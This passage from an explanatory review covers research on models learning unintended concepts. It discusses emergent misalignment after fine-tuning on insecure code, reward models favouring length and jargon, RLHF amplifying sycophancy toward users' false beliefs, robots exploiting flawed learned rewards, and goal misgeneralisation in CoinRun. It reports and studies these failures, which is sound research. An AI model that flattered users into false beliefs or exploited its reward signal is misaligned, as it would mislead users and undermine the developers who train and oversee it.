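Lost safety training cannot explain all of the misalignment, though. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had much less safety training to lose. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and found almost no misalignment. The content of the answers therefore matters, even if some kinds of harmless text also do damage.

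The evidence on reversing the effect is also disputed. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly rapid recovery when they retrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on safe financial advice, and further training on risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so these examples were ambiguous too, and the model could have learned to write longer answers. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The secure-code result came from a different model and different data, so this doesn't refute it, but it is a good reason to check the length of the secure-code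 answers.

### Large differences between models and datasets

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model showed a behaviour in a share $r$ of its answers before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

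$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 50% to 70% gives a shift of 0.4, because it covers 20 of the 50 points available. The table gives the average shift over all behaviours and datasets:

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
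| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Model size does not explain the order. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its shift may come from worse answers rather than harmful ones. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because its unusual design kept LoRA training from reaching much of the network. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the results do not show how much repeated runs would vary.

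The original insecure code had a surprisingly small effect. After training on it, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies have taken from Betley and colleagues. Discrimination shifted by 0.18, but this did not show up in the answers to those questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* notes that Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, neither of which Domingues and colleagues tested. Apparently, the same 6,000 examples can teach one model the broad rule but barely change another.

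## Reward models and agents trained on signals that fit two goals

The insecure-code examples were answers for a model to imitate. Developers also train language models on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A network called a *reward model* learns to score answers from many such choices. Developers then use its scores in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

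A comparison records which answer a person chose but not why. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the person may have weighed correctness, safety, politeness and clarity. If the chosen answer is both correct and longer in every pair, the reward model could learn either "correct answers are better" or "long answers are better".

### From comparisons to scores

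Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ of two answers into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training reduces $-\ln P$ for the choices people made.

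Suppose a reward model receives just two numbers for each answer, its correctness and its length in tens of words, and multiplies them by weights $w_c$ and $w_l$ to get a score. In every training pair, the preferred answer is more correct by 1 and longer by 3. The loss for a pair is $L = -\ln\sigma(w_c + 3w_l)$, and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = -(1-P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_l} = -3(1-P)$$

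where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the person's choice. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, so every step adds three times as much to the length weight as to the correctness weight. If both start at zero, they stay in the ratio 1 to 3 however long training continues.

A conflict item pairs a short correct answer with a wrong answer that is 30 words longer. With weights $k$ and $3k$, the correct answer gains $k$ for correctness and loses $9k$ for length, so it scores $8k$ below the wrong one. One gradient step with a step size of 1 gives $k = 0.5$. The model then assigns a probability of 99.3% to the preferred answer in the training pairs, but only 1.8% to the short correct answer in the conflict item.

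This result depends on the unit of length. If length is measured in hundreds of words, the same 30 words count as 0.3, the weights grow in the ratio 1 to 0.3, and the short correct answer scores higher by $k(1 - 0.09) = 0.91k$, even though the answers and labels are the same as before. Gradient descent puts more weight on whichever feature has the larger numerical difference.

Real reward models compute their own features from text, so nobody chooses a unit for length. Features can still differ in something like scale, because a feature that strongly affects a network's internal activity needs only a small change in the weights to affect the score. Many training methods also adjust the step size for each weight. Adam, one of the most common, would give the two features equal weights here, and the long wrong answer would still win, by $2k$ instead of $8k$.

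Real reward models also don't start from zero, because developers usually build them from a trained language model. If the length weight started at 2, the model would already give the preferred answers a probability of 99.8%. The first step would then add only 0.0025 to the correctness weight, compared with 0.5 from a start at zero, because length would leave almost no error for training to correct.

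### Robots that optimise a learned score

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens when a robot optimises a score learned from comparisons. Their reward models were small networks with two hidden layers. The simulated robots had to reach a target with a two-jointed arm, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

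The comparisons came from a known formula for the true goal, so in the main experiment every label was right. The table shows how often the robot succeeded after training on the learned score, with the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons in brackets. The last column is for robots trained directly on the true goal:

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True goal |
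|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 4.0% (93.9%) | 5.3% (96.2%) | 10.0% (96.6%) | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 5.7% (89.1%) | 43.7% (96.0%) | 60.3% (97.6%) | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 0.0% (86.9%) | 0.3% (91.8%) | 1.3% (92.8%) | 97.0% |

When the reward model was trained on the largest set of comparisons, the reaching robot arm folded up and spun. Good attempts in the training data had slightly faster joints than bad ones, and the reward model had learned to reward speed. It gave the spinning arm an average total reward of 45.0 and a properly trained arm only 3.4, so the fault lay in the reward model and not in how well the robot had optimised the reward.

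Joint speed was a *distractor*, an input that has no effect on the true goal. The reaching task had several others, including the angles of the joints and the position of the target. The robot did worse as the reward model received more distractors, and removing them all greatly improved its performance.

Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was relevant to the goal. Let $d$ be the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward is closeness to the mouth, $-|d|$. In front of the face, $-|d|$ and $d$ are equal, and the spoon stayed there in nearly all the training attempts. The reward model learned something like $d$, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

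The reward models did well on new comparisons because those came from the same kinds of attempt as the training data and included few conflict items. Reinforcement learning then searches for the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, which can lead the robot to the conflict items that were rare in the comparisons. A concept that is wrong only in rare situations can therefore do much more damage in a reward model than in a classifier.

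Using 67 times as many comparisons helped a lot with feeding but very little with the other two tasks. For scratching, the reward model had to combine contact, movement and a limit on force. The reward model had all the necessary inputs, but the robot did much better when the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. As in the experiments on easy and hard features, the network seems to have learned something simpler.

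Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons from the robot's own attempts over 50 rounds, which should have supplied conflict items, but the robot still performed poorly. They call the experiment preliminary and don't explain the result.

### Lists, length and jargon

Reward models for text can have similar problems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four reward models favour answers that are long, formatted as lists, full of jargon, flattering to the user, or vague. All four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

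To vary one feature at a time, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both would contain any other effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority judgment was used.

The reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. The models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 21% of the time. The models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than people did. Models and people both chose lists almost 90% of the time. The models chose flattering answers somewhat less often than people, who chose them about half the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority on 39% of pairs.

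The models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, so they did not prefer it, but unlike people they failed to avoid it. The result for vagueness may partly reflect a preference for lists, because in the paper's example the vague answer is a series of headed points and the specific one is continuous prose. The judges for vagueness were three of the researchers, because the questions needed expert knowledge.

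Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one of the two answers contained a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

People like lists even when nothing else changes, so a reward model that favours lists has learned a real preference from the labels. But people usually reject jargon when nothing else changes, although answers with jargon won slightly more than half of the training comparisons. Jargon probably appeared alongside something people did want, such as expert knowledge. The labels then fitted both "knowledgeable answers are better" and "technical words are better", and the reward models gave some weight to technical words. This isn't certain, because the people who judged the matched pairs didn't label the training data.

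### What counterexamples teach

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterexamples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, adding 250 ordinary comparisons for lists and for jargon. In the worked example, adding an equal number of pairs in which the correct answer is shorter by 3 would keep the length weight at zero, because the two kinds of pair would push it equally in opposite directions.

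The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
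| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The models' choices clearly moved closer to people's only for jargon and vagueness. The models chose the longer version less often, but their choices on length may have differed from people's as much as before. Their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

The counterexamples are also ambiguous. The rejected answer was already the worse one, and after the rewrite it is also the only one with a list, so the pair fits both "lists make an answer worse" and "lists don't matter". Learning the first rule would be a mistake, since people like lists. That mistake may explain why disagreement over lists rose slightly, if that rise wasn't chance. If the list were added to the better answer in half of the new pairs, those pairs wouldn't train the model to penalise lists.

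### When people prefer the wrong answer

Counterexamples of this kind contradict the original labels when people really do favour the unwanted feature. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this situation for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and compare each answer $a$ that agrees with each answer $c$ that corrects it. If people choose $a$ with probability $P$, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that $a$ scores $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ higher than $c$. The average over all such pairs is

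$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(a \text{ preferred to } c)}{1 - P(a \text{ preferred to } c)}\right]$$

For a reward model that reproduces people's choices exactly, $B$ is the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. If $B$ is positive, the labels themselves favour agreement, and more labels of the same kind won't help.

Even with a majority for agreement, $B$ can be negative. Suppose people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the total is negative and correction gets the higher average score.

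Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in scores into a large change in behaviour. In an idealised version, training changes the probability of an answer $y$ from $\pi_0(y)$ to a value proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a language model initially agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and people prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers score 0.41 above all correcting ones, training with $\beta = 1$ raises the rate of agreement to 27%, and training with $\beta = 5$ raises it to 65%.

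Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions that came with a user's mistaken suggestion. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less common on the others.

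This confirms that optimising a score amplifies whatever raises it, but it doesn't show why agreement raises the score. The experiment measured reward models rather than people, so the gap could come from the labels or from how the reward models learned. The mathematical analysis rules out the second possibility by assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any set of scores.

Better evidence about the labels comes from a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite. It controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people judged answers to questions they hadn't written, and chose the flattering version only about half the time. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more when they label answers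 to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt, but haven't tested this.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the example above, $\lambda$ would be 0.41. The method requires a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them. They have not tried it in training.

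### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so some of its preferences may come from text it was trained on before any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

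Earlier work by Christian and colleagues examined two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". The new study used 54 questions and lists of words that psychologists had classified as being about *agency* (such as "success") or *communion* (such as "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever.

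The difference is relative, because even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both bases, using the same comparisons and settings. They report that the difference was surprisingly persistent as they varied the source and amount of data.

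Ordinary comparisons between answers probably contain little evidence about whether freedom is better than love. Both preferences would then fit the data, and the base model would determine which one the reward model learns, much as a large initial length weight would in the worked example. Gemma and Llama differ in design as well as in training text, so the comparison doesn't show which difference produced the preference. One-word answers are also very different from the paragraphs that reward models usually score.

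### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game that rewards an agent only for collecting a coin. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach the coin at the far right. It therefore earns the same reward on every level whether its goal is to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

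In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

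Counting how often an agent gets the coin doesn't reveal its goal, because an agent running to the right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may have come from dying less often. Levels in which the coin lies directly in the agent's path don't distinguish the two goals, and including them overstates the agent's interest in coins.

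The agents could have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish between the two. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward and guides training, had learned a different concept from the same levels. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to them.

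When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more reliably, and increasing that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents also learned to find coins anywhere when the training coins were spread over the last 20% of each level.

Variation didn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner helped somewhat, but agents kept going to the corner until the region was quite large. When the cheese is near the corner, an agent that goes to the corner still ends up close to it, so these mazes provide only weak evidence against the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization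 via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a similar maze. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets, and minimax regret means making the largest such gap as small as possible. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret only in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so reducing its worst regret means doing better in those mazes.

### Colour, shape and earlier goals

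Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it went by colour rather than shape. But the test used only one pair of objects, and a gem may be easier to see than a thin line.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used many more objects and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each on an object with one of four shapes and one of three colours, then trained copies of them on a second object to produce 96 more. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. Of the individual features, crosses had the most influence on what agents pursued in new mazes, and the colour black had the least.

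The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not required the agents to rank objects they had never been rewarded for reaching.

Agents kept some of their preference for the first object's features after training on the second, even when the second object had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent's preference for red grew stronger and it learned much less about the second object's shape. Similarly, the reward model that starts with a large weight on length hardly learns about correctness. Training an agent on the same two objects in the opposite order could leave it with very different preferences.

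## Comparing models with people on category-learning tasks

Several of the experiments described so far compare a model's answers with people's, including the cue-conflict test and the ratings of altered objects. A match can mean several things. Suppose a person and a network both learn "dax" from red cubes, then correctly label 90% of new red cubes in badly lit photographs. Their accuracy is equal, but they may fail on different photographs. If they fail on the same ones, they probably find the same things hard to see, but one could still have learned that "dax" means "cube" and the other that it means "red thing". Testing both on blue cubes and red balls would show whether they extend the word in the same way. An experimenter could also ask each what "dax" means, though a learner can state one rule and follow another.

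Only the conflict items directly test which concept each has learned.

### Errors on the same items

Two learners who are usually right will agree on most items even if they have nothing else in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called *error consistency*:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

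Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items that both learners get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance if their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$. A $\kappa$ of 0 means that the learners agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items.

Two observers with 90% accuracy would agree by chance on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of items. If they actually agree on 88%, then $\kappa$ is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. On 100 items, each observer makes ten errors, and they err together on four items, compared with one expected by chance.

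The average $\kappa$ between two people on the cue-conflict images was 0.331. It was 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, an older network. A network modelled on the primate visual system matched people's errors no better, at 0.066, but closely matched ResNet-50's ($\kappa$ = 0.711).

The measure ignores which wrong answer a learner gives, so if a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, they count as agreeing. It also needs a right answer for every item, and a conflict item has none unless the experimenter chooses one of the candidates as correct. Unequal accuracy also limits the score. On black silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and the networks 54%. A person and a network with exactly those accuracies could not score above 0.56, even if the network failed on every silhouette that the person did.

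Geirhos and colleagues argue that a high $\kappa$ is necessary but not sufficient for two learners to be using the same strategy. Two sorting programs, for example, can put every list in the same order by different steps.

Small differences in $\kappa$ mean little. The 0.33 in the example would have a standard error of roughly 0.14 with 160 images, the number in the silhouette test. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for published values and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to rank models. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer vision models on a different set of distorted images. It had only one human response per image, so its data can't be used to measure agreement between people.

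### Six ways to divide eight objects

Psychologists have a standard set of categories for comparing learners. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used eight objects that were black or white, triangular or square, and large or small. There are six ways to divide these objects into two groups of four, if divisions count as the same when swapping features or their values turns one into the other. People saw one object at a time, guessed its group and were then told the correct answer.

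The table gives an example of each type. The error rates come from a 1994 replication by Nosofsky and colleagues, as reported by Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*. A block is 16 trials.

| Type | Objects in one group | Shortest formula | People's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black | 1 | None after four blocks |
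| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 | 3.2% on average |
| III | Large black and small triangular objects | 4 | 6.1% on average |
| IV | At least two of black, triangular and large | 5 | 6.5% on average |
| V | Black, but with the two small squares swapped between groups | 6 | 7.5% on average |
| VI | An odd number of black, triangular and large | 10 | About 10.6% even after 15 blocks |

The third column relates to an explanation Jacob Feldman proposed in 2000, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*. He argued that a concept's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest logical formula using only "and", "or" and "not". Length here is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. Type II needs four mentions, as in "black and triangular, or white and square". Type VI needs ten, because changing any one feature of an object moves it to the other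 group.

Feldman's published counts for Types I to VI were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the human order well. But his method of shortening formulas missed some shorter ones. "Large and black, or small and triangular" describes Type III in four mentions, the same as Type II, yet people make almost twice as many errors on Type III. Adding "exclusive or" to the permitted words would bring Type II down to two mentions, but it would also bring Type VI down to three, making it simpler than Type III. Type I has the shortest formula either way, but the predicted order of the other five types depends on which words are permitted.

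The order of difficulty for people also varies with the procedure. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) treats the usual order as specific to the standard experiment, and gives a more general one in which Type II is harder than Types III, IV and V. Four rhesus monkeys, tested on the first four types, found Type II the hardest. A model for which Type II is hard may therefore differ from people in the standard experiment but not in general.

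Jagadish and colleagues ran the task on Claude 2, a language model from 2023. It made almost no errors on most types after three blocks, but Type II was harder for it than Types III, IV and V. They also had Claude 2 write thousands of realistic classification problems, such as judging foods healthy or unhealthy from their sodium, fat and protein. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on these problems. Its learning curves were much closer to people's than those of a second transformer of the same design trained on artificial problems with linear rules. For the second transformer, Type II was as hard as Type VI.

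This suggests that the human order partly reflects the categories people meet in life. However, the researchers set the randomness of each network's answers to whatever level best matched people, which makes the fit less impressive. The network also stopped improving after four blocks, while people went on learning. An explicit preference for short rules gives a similar order. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) trained a network on concepts drawn according to such a preference, and the network followed the human order except in some settings, where Type II became harder than Type III.

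### Rules and remembered examples

Two learners can learn the same categories easily but use the features differently. A *rule-based* learner uses the fewest features that explain the labels, while an *exemplar-based* learner compares a new item with remembered examples on every feature. The report began with a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle and purple diamond both labelled "fep". Given these examples, a rule-based learner calls a green circle a dax, while an exemplar-based learner is undecided between dax and fep.

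Dasgupta and colleagues call this the *partial-exposure* test, because the learner has seen circles but only purple ones. For comparison, they run a *zero-shot* condition that leaves out the purple circle. Both kinds of learner should then call the green circle a dax, because it shares only its colour with any example. The fall in accuracy from the zero-shot condition to partial exposure measures how much a learner relies on exemplars.

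One test used film reviews, with sentiment as the true rule and the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. A small network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly if it had never seen "film" in training. When the training reviews included "film" with one sentiment only, accuracy fell to 30.1%. Exemplar-based learning alone would lower it to about 50%, so the word must also have been easier for the network to learn than the sentiment. When the word and the sentiment predicted the label equally well, the network followed sentiment only 19.7% of the time.

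More data can therefore make a network worse. An image network trained to tell men from women classified about 75% of blond men correctly when its training photographs included no blond people, and about 60% when they included blond women. Across six pairs of facial features, accuracy still fell after the researchers allowed for one feature being easier to learn than the other.

Dasgupta and colleagues say that people typically follow the rule in such cases, but their experiments on reviews and faces tested only networks. Other evidence suggests that people change strategy as they learn. Jagadish and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Smith and Minda in which people's early choices were consistent with comparing each item to an average member of each category, and their later choices with comparing it to remembered examples. The small transformer made the same change, but sooner.

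A transformer's strategy can also depend on how it receives the labelled examples. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues trained transformers on artificial items with two equally learnable features. When the networks learned the labels through changes to their weights, they followed the rule every time. When the labelled items appeared only in the input, as in a prompt, the networks gave the two competing labels equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would.

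Fine-tuning a model on some examples and putting the same examples in its prompt could therefore teach it different concepts. But a language model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-based when it learned from its prompt, while one with a billion weights was almost purely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues suggest that using rules helps a model predict ordinary text, and that only larger models learn to do so. In support, they showed that a small transformer also used rules when learning from its input if its training had required it to.

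The result for weights seems to conflict with the result on film reviews, where a network also learned by changing its weights but relied on exemplars. The two studies used different kinds of network and different data, and neither establishes which difference explains the apparent conflict.

Later work has looked for the same division in people. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) starts from the finding that people learn categories with a short rule better when the examples of each come in one block, and other categories better when the examples are mixed. It proposes that a single network can show both patterns, the first through in-context learning and the second through gradual changes to its weights.

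### Training a network on people's answers

A researcher can also train a network directly on human choices. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) first define a Bayesian model with a prior over concepts, draw many concepts from that prior, and train a transformer to predict labels as the Bayesian model would. They then fine-tune the transformer on people's answers.

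In one task, a hidden program produces certain numbers between 1 and 100, and people judge which others it might produce. After 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 53% and "even numbers" 5%. Most of that gap comes from the size principle. There are 50 even numbers but only 16 multiples of 6, so two examples favour the smaller set by $(50/16)^2$, or about 10 to 1. People mostly missed the multiples of 6 or found them unconvincing. In a fit to the fine-tuned network's answers, "even numbers" had a weight of 46%. On number sets it had not trained on, the network's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model.

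In another task, people learned which objects in a set were "wudsy", with rules such as "the largest blue object in the set", and got 78% right. The transformer got 69% right both before and after fine-tuning on human answers, but fine-tuning made it far better at predicting people's answers. For "the largest blue object", both people and the fine-tuned network sometimes wrongly accepted blue objects that weren't the largest.

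The method also improved predictions for the first four of Shepard's types, using data from 48 younger and 48 older adults. Lake and colleagues stress that the two stages are not a theory of how people acquire their inductive biases. A network trained on people's answers can reproduce their choices through a different process.

### Made-up instructions

Learning a language requires combining many rules, whereas each category has only one. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested how people combine rules in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). People studied 14 instructions in made-up words, each paired with a row of coloured circles. For example, "dax" might stand for one red circle and "dax fep" for three, so "fep" would mean "three times". They then had to produce the circles for ten new instructions, some longer than any they had studied.

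People were right about 80% of the time, and their errors were systematic. One common error was to give each word exactly one circle, as if "fep" were another colour. Another was to keep the circles in the order of the words when the rule reversed that order.

These errors suggest that people make default assumptions. To test this, Lake and Baroni gave other people instructions with no examples, so that no answer was better than any other. More than half of the 29 participants still answered in full agreement with three assumptions: one circle per word, circles in the order of the words, and different circles for different words (similar to mutual exclusivity).

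Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer on a long series of such tasks. The words had new meanings in each task, so the transformer had to work them out from the examples in its input. It matched people's accuracy and made the same kinds of error. But the researchers had put those kinds of error into its training data, so the result shows that a transformer can have these biases but doesn't show that it would develop them unaided. Lake and colleagues later fine-tuned the network on people's actual answers instead of using hand-designed errors, which improved its predictions of answers it had not seen.

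### Asking for the rule

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles about simple spatial and numerical ideas, such as "inside" or "above and below". A few pairs of coloured grids show a transformation, and the solver applies it to a new grid. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger and colleagues asked models to state their rule as well as produce the grid. They classed each rule as wrong, as expressing the intended idea, or as fitting the examples in some unintended way.

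An unintended rule that fits the examples is a rival candidate concept. For example, the puzzles can be given as text, with each colour written as a digit. If the largest shape in every example also has the highest digit, "keep the shape with the highest digit" fits the examples as well as "keep the largest shape".

With text input, the best models' rules were often shortcuts and expressed the intended idea substantially less often than people's rules did. With images, the models produced far fewer correct grids, but many of their rules still expressed the intended idea, even though the models failed to apply it. Accuracy alone would therefore overrate the models' grasp of the ideas with text and underrate it with images. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

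A stated rule is also only indirect evidence, because a model or a person can produce a grid in one way and then write a plausible rule that played no part in producing it. A new grid in which the largest shape has a low digit would test the two rules directly.

### Children and a network with the same pictures

Qiu and Leong (*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, 2026) tried to give children and a neural network the same task. Twenty-four children aged five to seven learned six made-up names, such as "modi", each based on size, shape or pattern. For each name, they saw six pairs of objects for six seconds per pair. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six pairs by saying, for example, "These are both modis". The children then picked out the modis among 12 new objects. The network, a ResNet-18, learned from the same pairs.

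The pairs also varied in what the researchers call alignment. With high alignment, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the feature that mattered. With low alignment they differed in other ways too, and two modis could share a colour as well as a pattern, so the examples were more ambiguous. The table gives the share correct:

| Feature and alignment | Children, one label | Network, one label | Children, six labels | Network, six labels |
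|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, high | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Shape, high | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Pattern, high | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| Size, low | 56% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Shape, low | 79% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Pattern, low | 81% | 72% | 82% | 93% |

Children did worst on size and the network did worst on shape. Extra labels helped the network with shape only when alignment was high, and made no reliable difference to the children overall. Qiu and Leong conclude that a single average would hide these patterns, and that a good model of children should succeed and fail under the same conditions as they do.

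The contrast between size and shape is large enough to take seriously, but the task differed more between the children and the network than intended. When a pair had no label, the children heard only "Look at these!", while the network received a signal that the two objects were of the same kind or of different kinds. The network also went through its training 200 times. Scoring differed too, because a child's score was the number of modis she found out of six, while the network lost marks for accepting non-modis. A child who picked all 12 objects would apparently get full marks. The 24 children were spread over three levels of labelling, so each figure for children is based on about eight of them.

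### What else can produce a difference

Even if the task were perfectly matched, people and networks would bring different prior experience to it. A five-year-old has handled thousands of objects and heard names for many of them, while a network that starts from random weights has no prior experience. Pretraining narrows this gap but creates another, because a language model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Textbooks have described Shepard's six types for decades, so a model could recognise the categories without having to learn them from the examples.

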